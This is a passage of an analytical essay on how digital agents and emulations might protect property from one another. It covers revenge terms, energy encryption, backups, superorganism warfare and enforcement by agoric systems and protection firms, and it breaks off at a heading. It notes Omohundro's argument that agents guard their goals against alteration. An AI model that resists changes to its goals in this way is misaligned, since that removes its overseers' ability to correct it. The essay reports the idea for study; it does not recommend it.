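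A revenge term does harm when deterrence fails. A might attack by mistake, or a third agent might stage an attack and frame A. B then retaliates even though it gains no resources by doing so. If A also has a revenge term, and it covers B's retaliation, A strikes back in the same way. After one exchange, each side has spent 15 units and suffered 40 units of damage, so together they have lost 110 units over a theft of 20 that may never have happened. Each retaliation can count as a new offence, so the exchange can continue until one side has nothing left to fight with. An agent that adopts a revenge term has chosen to become unforgiving in Clifton's sense.

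Omohundro argues that agents protect their goals from alteration, because an agent with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones. That makes a revenge term in an agent's goals credible, but also hard to remove when the agent would be better off without it. A narrower term would be safer. It could require strong evidence of who attacked, limit the damage to a fixed multiple of the loss, and lapse if the attacker paid compensation. But a clever attacker could exploit each of these limits, so an agent has to weigh better deterrence against the risk of a war it can't stop.

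## Making stolen resources useless to the thief

A revenge term deters theft through the threat of later harm to the thief. An owner can also try to make sure that a thief loses more by attacking than it gains. Omohundro proposed defences of this kind after asking what agents could do to one another in a fight limited only by the laws of physics, a question he calls physical game theory.

### When the stronger agent cannot win

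In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) expects an attacker to win if it has a large enough multiple of the defender's matter and energy, because it can then attack every small part of the defender at once with overwhelming force. Below that multiple, he thinks a weaker defender could survive for a long time.

Suppose an agent needs three servers to overpower each of its rival's servers. If B has 100 servers, A needs 300 to take them all, and B can take over A only if A has about 33 or fewer. Between those limits, neither can conquer the other, so the balance is stable. With 250 servers, for example, A is much stronger than B but still can't take over, whereas under the contest function any lead in arms brings some gain.

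This is only a sketch. With 250 servers, A could send 150 against half of B's machines and use the other 100 to hold off the rest. The band therefore exists only if B can hide, move or reinforce whatever A attacks. Omohundro gave no figure for the multiple and wrote that detailed models still had to be developed. The multiple also matters for enforcement, because an enforcer would need the same advantage over a thief.

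Agents inside the band can still make each other waste resources by threatening each other. An unthreatened agent would do best to stay compact, which shortens communication delays, and to compute slowly, which saves energy. Under threat, it would spread out and act fast, which would use more energy.

To do damage, an attacker has to use something the defender doesn't know or can't respond to. Omohundro (2010), in *Complexity, Virtualization, and the Future of Cooperation*, gives the example of a projectile. If the defender detects the projectile in time and can catch it, the defender gains the projectile's matter and energy.

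### Mutually assured distraction

Each agent therefore has a reason to make itself hard to observe and predict. B could keep rearranging its machines by a secret rule, so that A has to use energy to sense them, memory to record them and computing time to predict what they will do. If A needs 20 units of tracking for every unit B spends on rearrangement, A has to spend 200 units a day to keep up with B's 10. Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, calls it "Mutually Assured Distraction" when both sides do this. Both would gain by agreeing to stop.

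The defence depends on problems that are easier to pose than to solve. An ordinary computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but may need an impractically long time to recover them from the product. Omohundro suggests that a weak agent could set a stronger one a problem like this and cooperate only once it received the answer, which is easy to check. This works only if the stronger agent wants cooperation, since one that just wants to seize the weak agent's servers can ignore the problem.

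Omohundro assumes that P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved quickly by any general method. Its truth would not guarantee that the defence works, because it concerns only the hardest cases. It could be true even if only one puzzle in a million were hard, and then A would solve almost every puzzle B set. B needs puzzles that are hard when chosen at random. Cryptographers have good candidates, but nobody has proved that they are hard.

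Distraction might also help agents to cooperate. Suppose A and B meet 1,000 times and each can gain by cheating at any meeting. Both will cheat at the last meeting, when nobody can retaliate. Since they expect that, they will also cheat at the 999th, and so on back to the first. A theorem by Abraham Neyman shows how limited memory can prevent this. A program with fewer than 1,000 internal states can't count to the last meeting, so it does best to cooperate for as long as its partner does. Programs with somewhat more memory can make each other memorise and repeat long random sequences, which uses up the states they would need for counting.

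This offers little protection because counting takes so little memory. Ten bits are enough to count to 1,000. Omohundro replies that even a small counter may use more resources than an agent gains by cheating once at the end. That may be true of small trades, but an agent could gain much more by cheating if its last meeting were a chance to seize a data centre.

### Energy that only its owner can use

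Energy encryption reduces what a successful thief gains. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, described it for an agent that stores starlight:

1. B scrambles its stored energy according to a secret key, so that the store looks disordered to everyone else.
2. When B needs energy, it uses the key to put the store back in order.
3. If A attacks, B deletes the key, and A captures a store from which it can extract no work.
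4. A foresees this and offers to buy the energy instead.

In *Energy encryption*, Linksvayer found the idea neat but seemingly impossible. A reader, Nick Hay, replied with a possible design. A temperature difference between two boxes of gas can drive an engine until the gases mix and become lukewarm. B could divide the hot and cold gas into tiny cubes and shuffle them according to its key. The cubes would be so small that measuring one would make it lukewarm, so a thief could not find the hot ones without destroying the temperature difference. With the key, B could reverse the shuffle and run its engine, provided that moving the cubes used almost no energy.

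Suppose the store is worth 100 units to A, and an attack costs 15 units and succeeds half the time. If A can salvage a fraction s of a captured store, its average profit is

0.5 × 100s − 15

Suppose agent A can spend 15 units on an attack that has a 50 per cent chance of capturing agent B's energy, which is worth 100 units to A. If A can use all the energy it captures, it gains 35 units on average. The attack is profitable only if A can use more than 30 per cent of the energy, so if encryption limits A to 20 per cent, it loses 5 units on average. A would do better to buy the energy. If it is worth 80 units to B, A can offer 90 for it and both gain 10. A stronger attacker is harder to deter. If A succeeded 90 per cent of the time and spent only 5 units, it would profit if it could use more than 5.6 per cent of the energy.

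Weak encryption leaves B open to extortion. In another comment on the post by Linksvayer, Shulman imagines a defender that can destroy 25 per cent of its reserves and an attacker that would lose the equivalent of 5 per cent in combat. The attacker would net 70 per cent by attacking, so the defender could avoid a war and survive by gradually handing over 71 per cent.

### What physics allows

Nobody has demonstrated this proposed form of energy encryption, but theoretical work suggests that the principle is sound. In one example, each gas molecule in a container is in either the left half, written 0, or the right half, written 1. If every molecule is on the left, the gas can expand and do work. *Causality* (2016) explains that molecules arranged like the binary digits of pi can do just as much work, because a reversible process can turn one arrangement into the other. It uses this to connect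 extracting work with compressing data. The digits look random, but anyone who knows the rule can undo the arrangement, and a secret key could serve as the rule.

Each molecule would provide very little energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. To store one joule, roughly enough to lift an apple a metre, B would have to control the positions of about 350 billion billion molecules, although that many molecules make up only a small amount of gas.

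Arora, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Work Extraction*, prove that some quantum systems could act as encrypted stores. An agent with the key can efficiently extract a large amount of work, while an efficient agent without it gets practically none. A completely disordered store yields no work, so a thief who could extract work from an encrypted store could tell the two apart by measuring their energy, and the encryption would be insecure.

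The proof assumes that shuffles generated from a short key can look random even to a quantum computer. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The proof also applies only to isolated systems and to thieves that return any borrowed memory to its starting state. *Learning to erase quantum states* (2025) reports a related limit, that an agent with limited computing power can't erase certain random-looking states with less energy than it needs to erase truly random ones.

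*Unconditional Proofs-of-Work and Other Possibilities of Thermodynamic Cryptography* (Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, 2022) shows another design, which splits free energy between two holders without relying on computationally hard problems. Suppose two memories contain the same random string, such as 1011. Either one alone is useless as a source of energy, however powerful the thief's computers are. Someone with both can use the first to reset the second to 0000 without expending energy, and the ordered memory can then do work. But the two halves are the same size, so B can't carry the missing half around like a short password.

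Other proposals protect energy in transit. *A Protocol for Quantum Energy Distribution* (2008) describes how customers can use secret information to draw energy from a chain of quantum particles. An outsider who tries to do so without that information loses energy on average. Linksvayer also quotes a proposal for wireless chargers that vary their frequency unpredictably, so that only a receiver with the key can follow the changes. Neither method would protect stored energy that a thief had already captured.

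### What encryption leaves exposed

A thief may be able to use an encrypted store without decrypting it. According to a comment on Linksvayer's post, the cryptographer Ralph Merkle objected that an attacker could still collect the hydrogen atoms and fuse them. Fusion releases several hundred million times as much energy per atom as one scrambled bit holds at room temperature. Encryption keeps salvage low only if most of the store's value lies in how B has arranged it.

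Encryption also doesn't protect B's matter, space or position. If A wants B's processors, or B's site near a power station, A loses nothing when B deletes the key.

B also has to convince A that it will delete the key. Once A is winning, it can offer to spare B in exchange for the key, and B may well accept. Automatic deletion weakens A's threat because it leaves B with nothing to hand over. But a system that deletes the key at the first sign of attack destroys the store even in the half of cases where B would have won. False alarms may also trigger it, and a 1 per cent chance of one each week adds up to a 41 per cent chance of losing the store within a year. B could keep a spare key elsewhere, but A might find it or force B to reveal where it is.

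Dividing control among allies would make coercion harder. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf extend their scheme to any number of holders, who must all combine their shares before anyone can use the energy. A would then have to capture or coerce every holder, but B would lose the store if a single ally disappeared.

Making resources useless to a thief does not deter an attacker that only wants its rival gone. Omohundro describes possible agents whose goals reward using up free energy or destroying other agents. These agents would still have a reason to attack if the defender deleted the key to its resources. Bostrom suggested that the defender might still bargain with such an agent if the agent was unsure of its own survival. The two would build a successor to replace them both, which would pursue the defender's goals inside a protected zone and destruction everywhere else. Omohundro warns that the transition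 would be very dangerous for both and would offer many opportunities for deception.

### Locking stolen phones

Phone makers have tried a similar defence. In September 2013 Apple introduced a lock that prevents anyone from setting up a stolen iPhone without the owner's password. New York's attorney general reported that robberies of Apple products in New York City were about a fifth lower in the first five months of 2014 than in the same months of 2013. Thefts of Samsung phones, which had no comparable lock for most of that period, rose by more than 40 per cent.

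Officials credited the lock, but robbery was falling across the city anyway. The increase in Samsung thefts suggests that some thieves changed targets, though it could also have happened because more people were carrying Samsung phones. If thieves did switch, the lock protected iPhone owners partly by shifting theft to other people. Similarly, if an agent encrypted its energy, thieves might turn to a neighbour that had not.

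Phone theft rose sharply in London in the early 2020s, even though owners could lock almost any smartphone remotely. Thieves can still profit by selling the parts, tricking owners into revealing their passwords or snatching phones that are already unlocked, and for many of them this is evidently worth the risk.

### When both sides invest more

Energy encryption would also fail if A broke into B's computers and copied the key. In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, including in computer security, this can help attackers at first and defenders later.

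Suppose B's software has ten flaws. A and B each find any given flaw with probability q, independently of each other, and B repairs every flaw it finds before A can use it. A can then exploit each flaw with probability q(1 − q), which is highest when q is one half.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws A can exploit, on average | Chance that A has at least one way in |
|---|---|---|
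| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

If AI raised q from 10 to 50 per cent, B would become less safe even though its own tools had improved as much as A's. B would be safer than it was at 10 per cent only if q rose above 90 per cent.

B also has to repair the flaws it finds. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a test by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which AI found 77 per cent of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61 per cent. At least 16 per cent of the planted flaws would therefore be unrepaired and known to an attacker with the same tools. The report adds that AI coding assistants can introduce new flaws, an effect the table leaves out. But an attacker usually needs several steps, and the defender may detect any of them. If each of five steps goes unnoticed 80 per cent of the time, the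 whole attack goes unnoticed only 33 per cent of the time.

Direct contests between AI agents have not shown a clear advantage for attackers. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compares agents that attacked and defended computers in live competitions. When a defence counted only if the service kept running, there was no statistically significant difference between how often defenders succeeded and how often attackers broke in. This does not prove that the two sides were equal, and real defenders often repair systems more slowly than competitors do.

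The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI has made attacks faster and larger, mostly by speeding up existing methods, but that it is still uncertain whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Attackers can use tools that often fail, but defenders of critical systems are slow to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check their reliability.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps defenders only if they keep investing. An emulation on a subsistence wage might not be able to afford to search for its own flaws. Better tools would then mainly help thieves, unless someone else found the flaws and shared the repairs.

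## Casualties and lost collaboration

When defences fail, agents can lose resources to thieves and enemies. War also destroys some agents, and fear of theft keeps others from working together. Casualties are harder to define among agents than among people, because an agent that loses its server may be running on another within the hour.

### What a backup cannot restore

*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), a philosophical essay, imagines a conscious robot called Shriya who pays for an expensive backup once a year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new body arrives with her mind as it was five months before. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke up in August, and she has to retake a knitting course. Death would then be a matter of degree, depending on the age of the backup. If the last backup had been ten years old, she would have lost much more. If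 it dated from when she was five, the restored child would probably grow into a very different person.

How much an agent loses depends partly on how often it can afford a backup. If a backup costs b, a day's experience is worth v to the agent, and the chance of destruction each day is h, the best number of days between backups is roughly

√(2b / hv)

The best backup interval balances the resources used in copying against the experience at risk, which is half an interval on average. If a backup uses 1 unit of resources, experience is worth 10 units a day and the daily risk of destruction is 0.1 per cent, the agent should copy itself about every 14 days, and would lose a week of experience on average if destroyed. If war raises the daily risk to 5 per cent, the best interval falls to two days. Each destroyed agent then loses only a day or so, but backups and expected losses together rise from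 0.14 to 1 unit a day. Half of that goes to backups, which even agents that survive the war have to make.

Restoring a backup also takes a new machine, and the victim earns nothing while it waits for one. If an emulation on a subsistence wage cannot pay for the machine, its backup could stay in storage indefinitely.

The worst loss is a whole lineage, meaning every copy descended from one original. Suppose a lineage keeps copies at ten sites, and an enemy has an independent, even chance of destroying each site. The chance of losing all ten is then about 0.1 per cent. But copies tend to share weaknesses. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that an attacker could experiment on exact copies of a mind, perfect a psychological attack and then use it against the entire clan. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the enemy finds a flaw common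 to all ten sites, the risk of losing the lineage rises to about 2.1 per cent, and adding ten more sites would hardly reduce it. An attacker could also alter the stored copies instead of deleting them, so that the restored agents worked for the attacker.

### Losing nine-tenths of a population

Shriya may have been willing to parachute because she had a backup. Superorganisms might take much larger risks. Shulman imagines a contest between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. One is a superorganism, and the other consists of emulations that each care mainly about their own survival. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other completely, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants.

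Striking first would be disastrous for the self-concerned emulations, because each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. Even an emulation that cared only about its average income would gain from striking only if victory made the survivors more than ten times as rich. The superorganism could replace its lost members as it built new hardware from the spoils of war. Shulman concludes that losing 90 per cent of its members would be no worse for the superorganism than the deletions and replacements of an ordinary day. The threat of retaliation would therefore deter the self-concerned emulations but not the superorganism.

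Some members might accept such losses because they agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters is psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character, rather than the survival of the same individual. They could see being replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a day. Others might regard deletion as death but accept it for the sake of the group. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her projects. Lineages could also cultivate this loyalty. If A creates B and C and cares equally about both, it will want them to care equally about each other and can train them to do so.

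How quickly the superorganism recovers depends on how fast it can build machines. A population reduced to a tenth needs about 3.3 doublings to recover, or about 13 weeks if it doubles every four weeks. The table compares this with growth of 3 per cent a year, a respectable rate for a human economy.

| Share of population and hardware lost | Doublings needed | Recovery at one doubling every four weeks | Recovery at 3% a year |
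|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 4 days | 4 years |
| 50% | 1 | 4 weeks | 23 years |
| 90% | 3.3 | 13 weeks | 78 years |
| 99% | 6.6 | 27 weeks | 156 years |

These figures hold only if the survivors can keep growing at the pre-war rate, which they could not do if retaliation had destroyed the only chip factory. If replacing the factory took 20 weeks and nothing else could grow in the meantime, recovery would take 33 weeks. A shortage of minds would not delay recovery, because one saved copy can be run on any number of new machines.

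An attacker that captures machines intact may not need to rebuild. Bostrom and Shulman observe that massacring a human population destroys a country's production, but an attacker that hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can take over the production along with the hardware. If two powers have 100 servers each, and the attacker loses 90 of its own but seizes all 100 of its enemy's, it finishes with 110 and can immediately fill them from saved copies.

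Shulman's example has only two powers, which makes heavy losses look less serious than they might be. Suppose a third power of the same size stays out of the war and keeps doubling every four weeks. By the time the attacker has regained its original size, the third power is ten times as large, and it stays ten times as large if both continue to grow at the same rate. A superorganism that doesn't mind casualties would still have reason to fear a neighbour with ten times its resources.

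The contrast between the two populations also depends on where they keep their backups. Self-concerned emulations would have much less to fear from retaliation if they had copies out of range and regarded a restored copy as themselves. A superorganism that kept all its saved copies within range could lose everything. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest only that indifference to individual casualties may give some superorganisms a military advantage, provided the group can eventually recover.

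### Hanson's doubts about superorganisms

Hanson doubts that groups with such closely shared values would grow very large. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he notes that successful species and organisations often enforce shared values on a small scale, such as within a brain or a team, but much less across a whole species or nation. He is not convinced that anyone could store a large mind's values in a separate file and copy them unchanged. As the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting every difference could take a lot of resources. Agents can also coordinate badly even when their values are identical.

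Shulman proposes to deal with drift by deleting each member after a short period and starting again from the same saved copy. Hanson objects that this would slow innovation. Copies assigned to different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge their knowledge into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. He also thinks evolution and culture have already fitted human minds for loyal teams, so making emulations still more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

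In his view, property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits of coordination more cheaply. An emulation could agree, before it was created, to start with certain resources and to stop running when it could no longer cover its expenses.

These objections are more persuasive against a civilisation-wide superorganism than against the first-strike example. Hanson accepts that coordination can bring huge gains in war. He also expects many workers to be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and thinks such copies would find it somewhat easier to share values. An army could be made up of such copies, who would have to agree on little more than following orders and accepting deletion, and only until the war ended. Hanson's alternative might produce similar soldiers, since an emulation could also agree in advance to a short life with a high risk of destruction. But slower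 innovation could hurt a superorganism in a long rivalry, where better weapons might matter more than a tolerance for losses.

### Deaths that replacement does not undo

The deaths of a superorganism's members may be bad even if the superorganism does not mind losing them. Suppose an attack destroys 1,000 copies of one emulation that have spent a year in different places since their last common backup. Their group can restore 1,000 identical workers from the backup to do the work, but 1,000 years of separate experience will be gone, including each copy's new skills, plans and memories of friends.

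Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. If so, an attack that makes 900 identical copies suffer causes 900 times as much suffering as the same attack on one copy, even if a backup exists.

Quick replacement could even worsen matters by making early death routine. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) notes that a human baby takes nine months to produce, while a deleted mind can be replaced immediately with a fully developed one. The owner of a server might therefore delete its occupant whenever a more productive version became available. Many of the deleted minds would be psychologically mature but very young, and could have lived for a long time. If each occupant lasted a week, a thousand years of digital life would include about 52,000 deaths, compared with 12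 or 13 for people who live to 80. This difference matters a great deal if death is bad in itself, and not only because of the life it cuts short.

Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. If it is another instance, deleting it moments after copying may kill nobody. Philosophers disagree about a related case, in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. The survey did not cover a copy that has gone on to live its own life, and it seems harder to say that such a copy survives in another copy that remembers none of that life.

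A member's consent does not settle the question either. Bostrom and Shulman doubt that informed consent is enough to protect digital minds engineered to give it. The enemy power in Shulman's example never consented, and the first strike destroys it completely, so its lineages may have no copies left to restore.

### Joint work that never starts

Agents can also lose a great deal when nobody dies or steals anything. Suppose A and B would each earn 10 units more by working together than by working alone. To do so, each has to give the other access to a trained model worth 50 units. If each thinks there is a chance q that the other will steal the model, joint work is worth, on average,

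10 − 50q

Both therefore refuse if they think the chance of betrayal is above 20 per cent, and together they forgo a gain of 20 units.

Agents lose the benefits of collaboration even if both are honest. In a population where 30 per cent of agents would betray a partner and nobody can tell which, all of them refuse to collaborate, although in 49 per cent of possible pairs both agents are honest and would have worked together without trouble. An observer who counted thefts would find none and might conclude that property was secure.

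Dividing the project into stages can help. Suppose there are ten stages, and each one earns both agents 1 unit apiece but exposes an asset worth 5. If a dishonest partner steals at the first opportunity, an honest agent loses 4 units overall and leaves. If the partner is honest, the agent completes the project and gains 10. If 30 per cent of potential partners are dishonest, the average gain is 5.8 units, so the project is now worth starting. A more patient thief would wait until the last stage, but it could still take only 5 units. Some assets cannot be protected by staging. For example, an agent has nothing left to hold back once a partner has copied a model's weights.

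Backups create another difficulty for partners. In the essay about Shriya, she promises in July to give lectures in China, but the restored Shriya doesn't remember the promise and dreads giving them. The essay suggests that she should perhaps keep a promise made during a five-month gap in her memory, but perhaps not one made during a five-year gap. A dishonest agent could exploit this by accepting payment, deleting itself and returning from a backup that predates the deal. Its partners would want a contract that binds every later version of the agent, with a record kept where the agent cannot alter it.

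### Investment under threat

Agents also invest less when others may take what an investment produces. Suppose a server costs 100 units and will produce 120 before it wears out. If the insecure share is 0.2 and rivals take all of it, the owner keeps only 96, so the server is not worth buying. A server that would produce 130 is still worth buying, because the owner keeps 104. Insecurity therefore stops the least profitable projects first. Hanson and Shulman expect competition among emulations to push profits close to zero. In that case, insecurity could stop most projects, at least until a shortage of servers raised the earnings from each one.

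The Basque Country in northern Spain provides one estimate of how much a region can lose. The separatist group ETA killed almost 800 people over about 30 years and financed itself largely by kidnapping Basque businesspeople and extorting money from them. The region fell from third to sixth among Spain's 17 regions in output per person. But Spain as a whole was in recession when the violence was at its worst, and the Basque economy had unusual strengths and weaknesses, so a simple comparison would be misleading.

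Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003), in *The Economic Costs of Conflict*, compared the Basque Country with a weighted average of other Spanish regions, chosen to resemble its income, investment, industry, education and population density in the 1960s. The closest match was 85 per cent Catalonia and 15 per cent Madrid. Basque output per person stayed close to this average until 1975, when large-scale violence began. It then fell as much as 12 per cent below the average, and was about 10 per cent lower over the 1980s and 1990s.

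Several checks support the view that violence caused much of the gap. The gap widened after the worst years of killing, with the largest effect two to three years later. Industry's share of output fell by similar amounts in the Basque Country and its comparison group, 17 and 15 percentage points, so the decline of heavy industry seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. After ETA declared a truce in 1998, shares in 14 companies that did much of their business in the region outperformed those of 59 others once the truce became credible, and did worse than them as it collapsed. However, Catalonia became about 4 per cent richer than its own comparison group in the 1990s, probably because of the Barcelona Olympics, and this may exaggerate the Basque losses in those years.

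ETA killed about eight people per million inhabitants of the Basque Country each year. Losing so few workers could hardly have reduced output by a tenth on its own. Fear and extortion probably did more damage, and many entrepreneurs left. Abadie and Gardeazabal also cite cross-country comparisons that link political instability with lower investment, saving and growth, although slow growth can also cause instability.

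The effect of extortion on investment is the part of this most likely to apply to digital agents, because the server example works the same way for any owner. Fear of death may matter less to agents with backups, but kidnapping could frighten them more, since a kidnapper can copy its victim. Digital agents could also leave much faster, because an emulation can move to a safer data centre as quickly as the network can carry its file, whereas a Basque entrepreneur had to sell a house and a factory. The machines and power stations stay behind, so the owners of hardware in a dangerous place might suddenly lose their tenants. But if those tenants keep working elsewhere, the economy as a whole loses less than the region does.

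### Trade during and after a war

Agents that refuse to work together closely can still trade, but war interrupts this too. In *Collateral Damage*, Glick and Taylor (2005) studied trade between 172 countries from 1870 to 1997, using about 250,000 yearly observations of country pairs. They estimated how much each pair would normally trade, given the size and wealth of the two economies and their usual level of trade. They then measured how far trade fell when the two were at war.

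| | Trade compared with its normal level |
|---|---|
| Enemies during a war | 83% lower |
| Former enemies five years after a war | 42% lower |
| Former enemies eight years after a war | 21% lower |
| A country at war and a neutral one | 12% lower |

Trade between enemies fell by about 95 per cent in each of the two world wars. Wartime figures are scarce because countries at war often do not publish them, and only 75 pairs of countries had usable data. Countries that trade little with each other may also be more likely to fight. Glick and Taylor found that low trade helps to predict which countries will go to war with each other, but not when. Correcting for this made the estimated effect of war slightly larger. Their result for neutral countries is less certain. Other researchers have found that war had very little effect on neutral countries' trade, or even that this trade increased during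 the First World War.

In the revised version of *Collateral Damage*, Glick and Taylor (2010) estimate that the cost of lost trade may be at least as large as the direct costs of war, such as lost human lives and skills. For digital agents that can restore their dead from backups, lost trade could be a larger share of war's total cost.

The same percentages probably would not apply to digital agents. Part of the wartime fall in human trade comes from embargoes and the risks of doing business across a hostile border, and agents without governments or shipping would avoid some of this. Two enemies could still exchange tokens on a public blockchain, where a smart contract can make both halves of a trade happen together or not at all. They would find it much harder to hire each other, because a worker needs access to its employer's machines or data. War would therefore probably reduce trade in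 services that require such access more than it reduced simple exchange.

Trade might also recover at a different speed. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than people. At 1,000 times human speed, eight years of experience takes about three days. If trade returns as former enemies get used to peace, it could return very quickly, but the speed of machinery would still limit how fast power stations could be rebuilt. Superorganisms might be slow to forgive if they restart their members every day from a copy saved during the war, because those members would begin each day with their wartime hostility intact.

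Faster minds might also fight more often. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and revolutions were as frequent in digital minds' subjective time as they have been in human history, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them to live out a normal life. If an upheaval happened every 50 subjective years and digital minds ran 1,000 times faster than ours, humans would face one about every 18 days.

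### Secrets, repeated work and trusting only oneself

An agent that cannot protect a discovery from theft has reason to hide it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that much of a state's wealth might consist of the knowledge and skills in its digital minds, and that the state could lose it to a single act of piracy.

Secrecy wastes resources because others have to repeat the work. Suppose ten agents would each gain 40 units from a better way of training copies, and discovering it takes 30 units. If the first to find it could safely license it to the rest, the group would spend the 30 units once and come out 370 ahead. If everyone keeps the method secret, each agent has to spend 30 units to discover it, and their combined net gain is only 100. If the method is worth just 20 units to each agent, none of them will find it worthwhile to do the research alone, and the group misses a discovery that would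 have brought it a net gain of 170 units.

Agents that distrust strangers may prefer to work with their own copies. Suppose A needs someone to check its software for flaws. A specialist from another lineage would charge 10 units, while A's own copy is less skilled and would use computing time worth 15 units. Hiring the specialist saves 5 units but exposes an asset worth 50, so A uses its own copy if it thinks the specialist has more than a 10 per cent chance of being a thief. If every lineage does the same, each does many jobs that others could do better. Hanson's objection to superorganisms also applies, because a group that relies on one kind of mind gives up some of the benefits of specialisation.

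Some of this would happen even if property were perfectly secure. Hanson expects it to be efficient for many workers in the same field to be copies of one highly trained emulation, just as firms today standardise on one program. Only the work that a lineage keeps to itself out of fear counts as a loss from insecurity. Keeping that work within the lineage also makes shared weaknesses more dangerous. If A's copies write and check the lineage's software and guard its servers, they may all overlook the same flaw, and an intruder who finds it could reach everything the lineage owns.

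## Who could enforce property among digital agents

Agents could safely share more work with outsiders if an enforcer stopped thieves or made them return what they took. Possible enforcers range from an operating system to a world government. They differ in what they can prevent, how many resources they use, and whether anyone can keep them from stealing too.

### Rules built into the machine

In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed agoric systems, which are computers run as markets where programs buy processor time, storage and services from one another. A program in such a system has property because no other program can read or alter its contents, or use its share of the machine, without its consent.

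In an agoric system, a program can use a resource or contact another program only if it holds the right reference, a digital handle that nobody can forge. It can get a reference from its creator or from another program that already has it, or by making the resource itself. On an ordinary network, agent A can guess or steal the password to agent B's servers. In an agoric system, A can't address those servers unless someone with access passes on a reference. These rules make the theft impossible, while courts can only punish a thief afterwards. In *Comparative Ecology*, a companion paper, Miller and Drexler write that programs could no more steal than people can travel faster than light.

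The same rules stop agents from gaining resources by copying themselves. Many computers give every running program an equal turn on the processor, so if agents A and B are the only programs running, each gets half the time. If A then makes nine copies of itself, A and its copies get 10 of every 11 turns, or 91 per cent. In an agoric system, A owns half the time, and its copies have to share that half or buy more.

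This works without anyone understanding A's code, whereas program equilibrium requires agents to read or simulate one another. But the rules do not stop B from giving the wrong program a reference. The bot jaredfromsubway.eth lost $7.5 million in a similar way when it gave spending permissions to a thief's contracts.

Miller and Drexler expected fraud to persist and relied on reputation to contain it. Blacklists fail if a cheat can easily adopt a new name, so they thought agents would look for partners with good records instead. This requires only that agents cannot impersonate one another. A newcomer without a record could post a bond. Rating agencies could buy services anonymously, so that sellers could not tell which customers were testing them, and sell their findings.

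A more serious weakness is that a program running outside the protected system can ignore its rules, and so can anyone who opens the machine. Miller and Drexler suggested keeping valuable programs in vaults and selling access over a network, or running them in "opaque boxes", which contain a processor, memory, a battery and sensors that detect tampering. Each box receives encrypted software and decrypts it with a key that it erases if anyone breaks in. The intruder then can't copy B's software, but B still loses the box. Agents also have to trust the manufacturer, which owns the key.

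Miller and Drexler thought security checks and accounting would take too much computing time for very small programs, which would instead form groups whose members trusted one another. They also knew of no secure way for machines that distrust each other to exchange money without a trusted machine acting as a bank. Public blockchains now allow this, but they require many computers to do the same bookkeeping.

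Agoric rules therefore protect programs from one another almost completely, using few resources, when the programs run on a machine that all of them trust. The rules don't restrain the machine's owner, who can switch off any program or seize its hardware.

### Firms that sell protection

Agents that don't share a trusted machine could hire someone to protect them. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) describes how people without a government would come to do this. They first form groups whose members defend one another, but everyone is then always on call, and a quarrelsome member can drag the rest into disputes. Specialist firms then take over the work and adopt procedures for deciding which claims to support.

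Two protection firms will sometimes disagree about who is in the right. If they fight and one usually wins, the loser's clients move to the winner. If each wins near its own headquarters, they end up with separate territories. If they are evenly matched, they may tire of fighting and agree to accept a common court's rulings. Nozick concludes that almost everyone in an area will end up under one enforcement system that resembles a small state. Protection differs from other products because its value depends on how strong everyone else's protector is, so few clients will settle for the second-best firm.

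Digital agents could reach this point faster, since they can change protectors in seconds. Territory might depend on hardware instead of distance. A firm that controls a data centre's power supply would have a large advantage inside that building, even over a much bigger rival.

The economist Murray Rothbard thought that competing protection firms could stay separate and keep the peace. According to a Libertarianism.org essay on Nozick's book, he expected clients to sign up only with firms that had already agreed with their competitors on how to settle disputes. David Friedman argued in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973) that firms would have a commercial reason to keep the peace, because war is expensive and a firm that fights has to charge its clients more.

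Suppose two firms have 100 clients each, and five disputes a week arise between one firm's clients and the other's. If every dispute leads to a battle that costs each firm 30 units, each firm has to charge every client an extra 1.5 units a week. If an arbitrator instead charges each firm one unit per dispute, the extra charge is only 0.05 units, so clients would leave a firm that preferred to fight.

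The argument is weaker when a firm can fight for its rival's whole business. If each client brings a profit of 0.5 units a week, each firm earns 50 units a week. Equally matched firms have no reason to start a war, because each is as likely to lose its own profit as to gain its rival's. But a firm with an 80 per cent chance of victory would gain 30 units a week on average, and would recover the cost of a 400-unit war in about 13 weeks. The weaker firm could avoid the war by selling its clients to the stronger one, so the high cost of war may prevent fighting between firms without preventing a monopoly.

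### When protectors become predators

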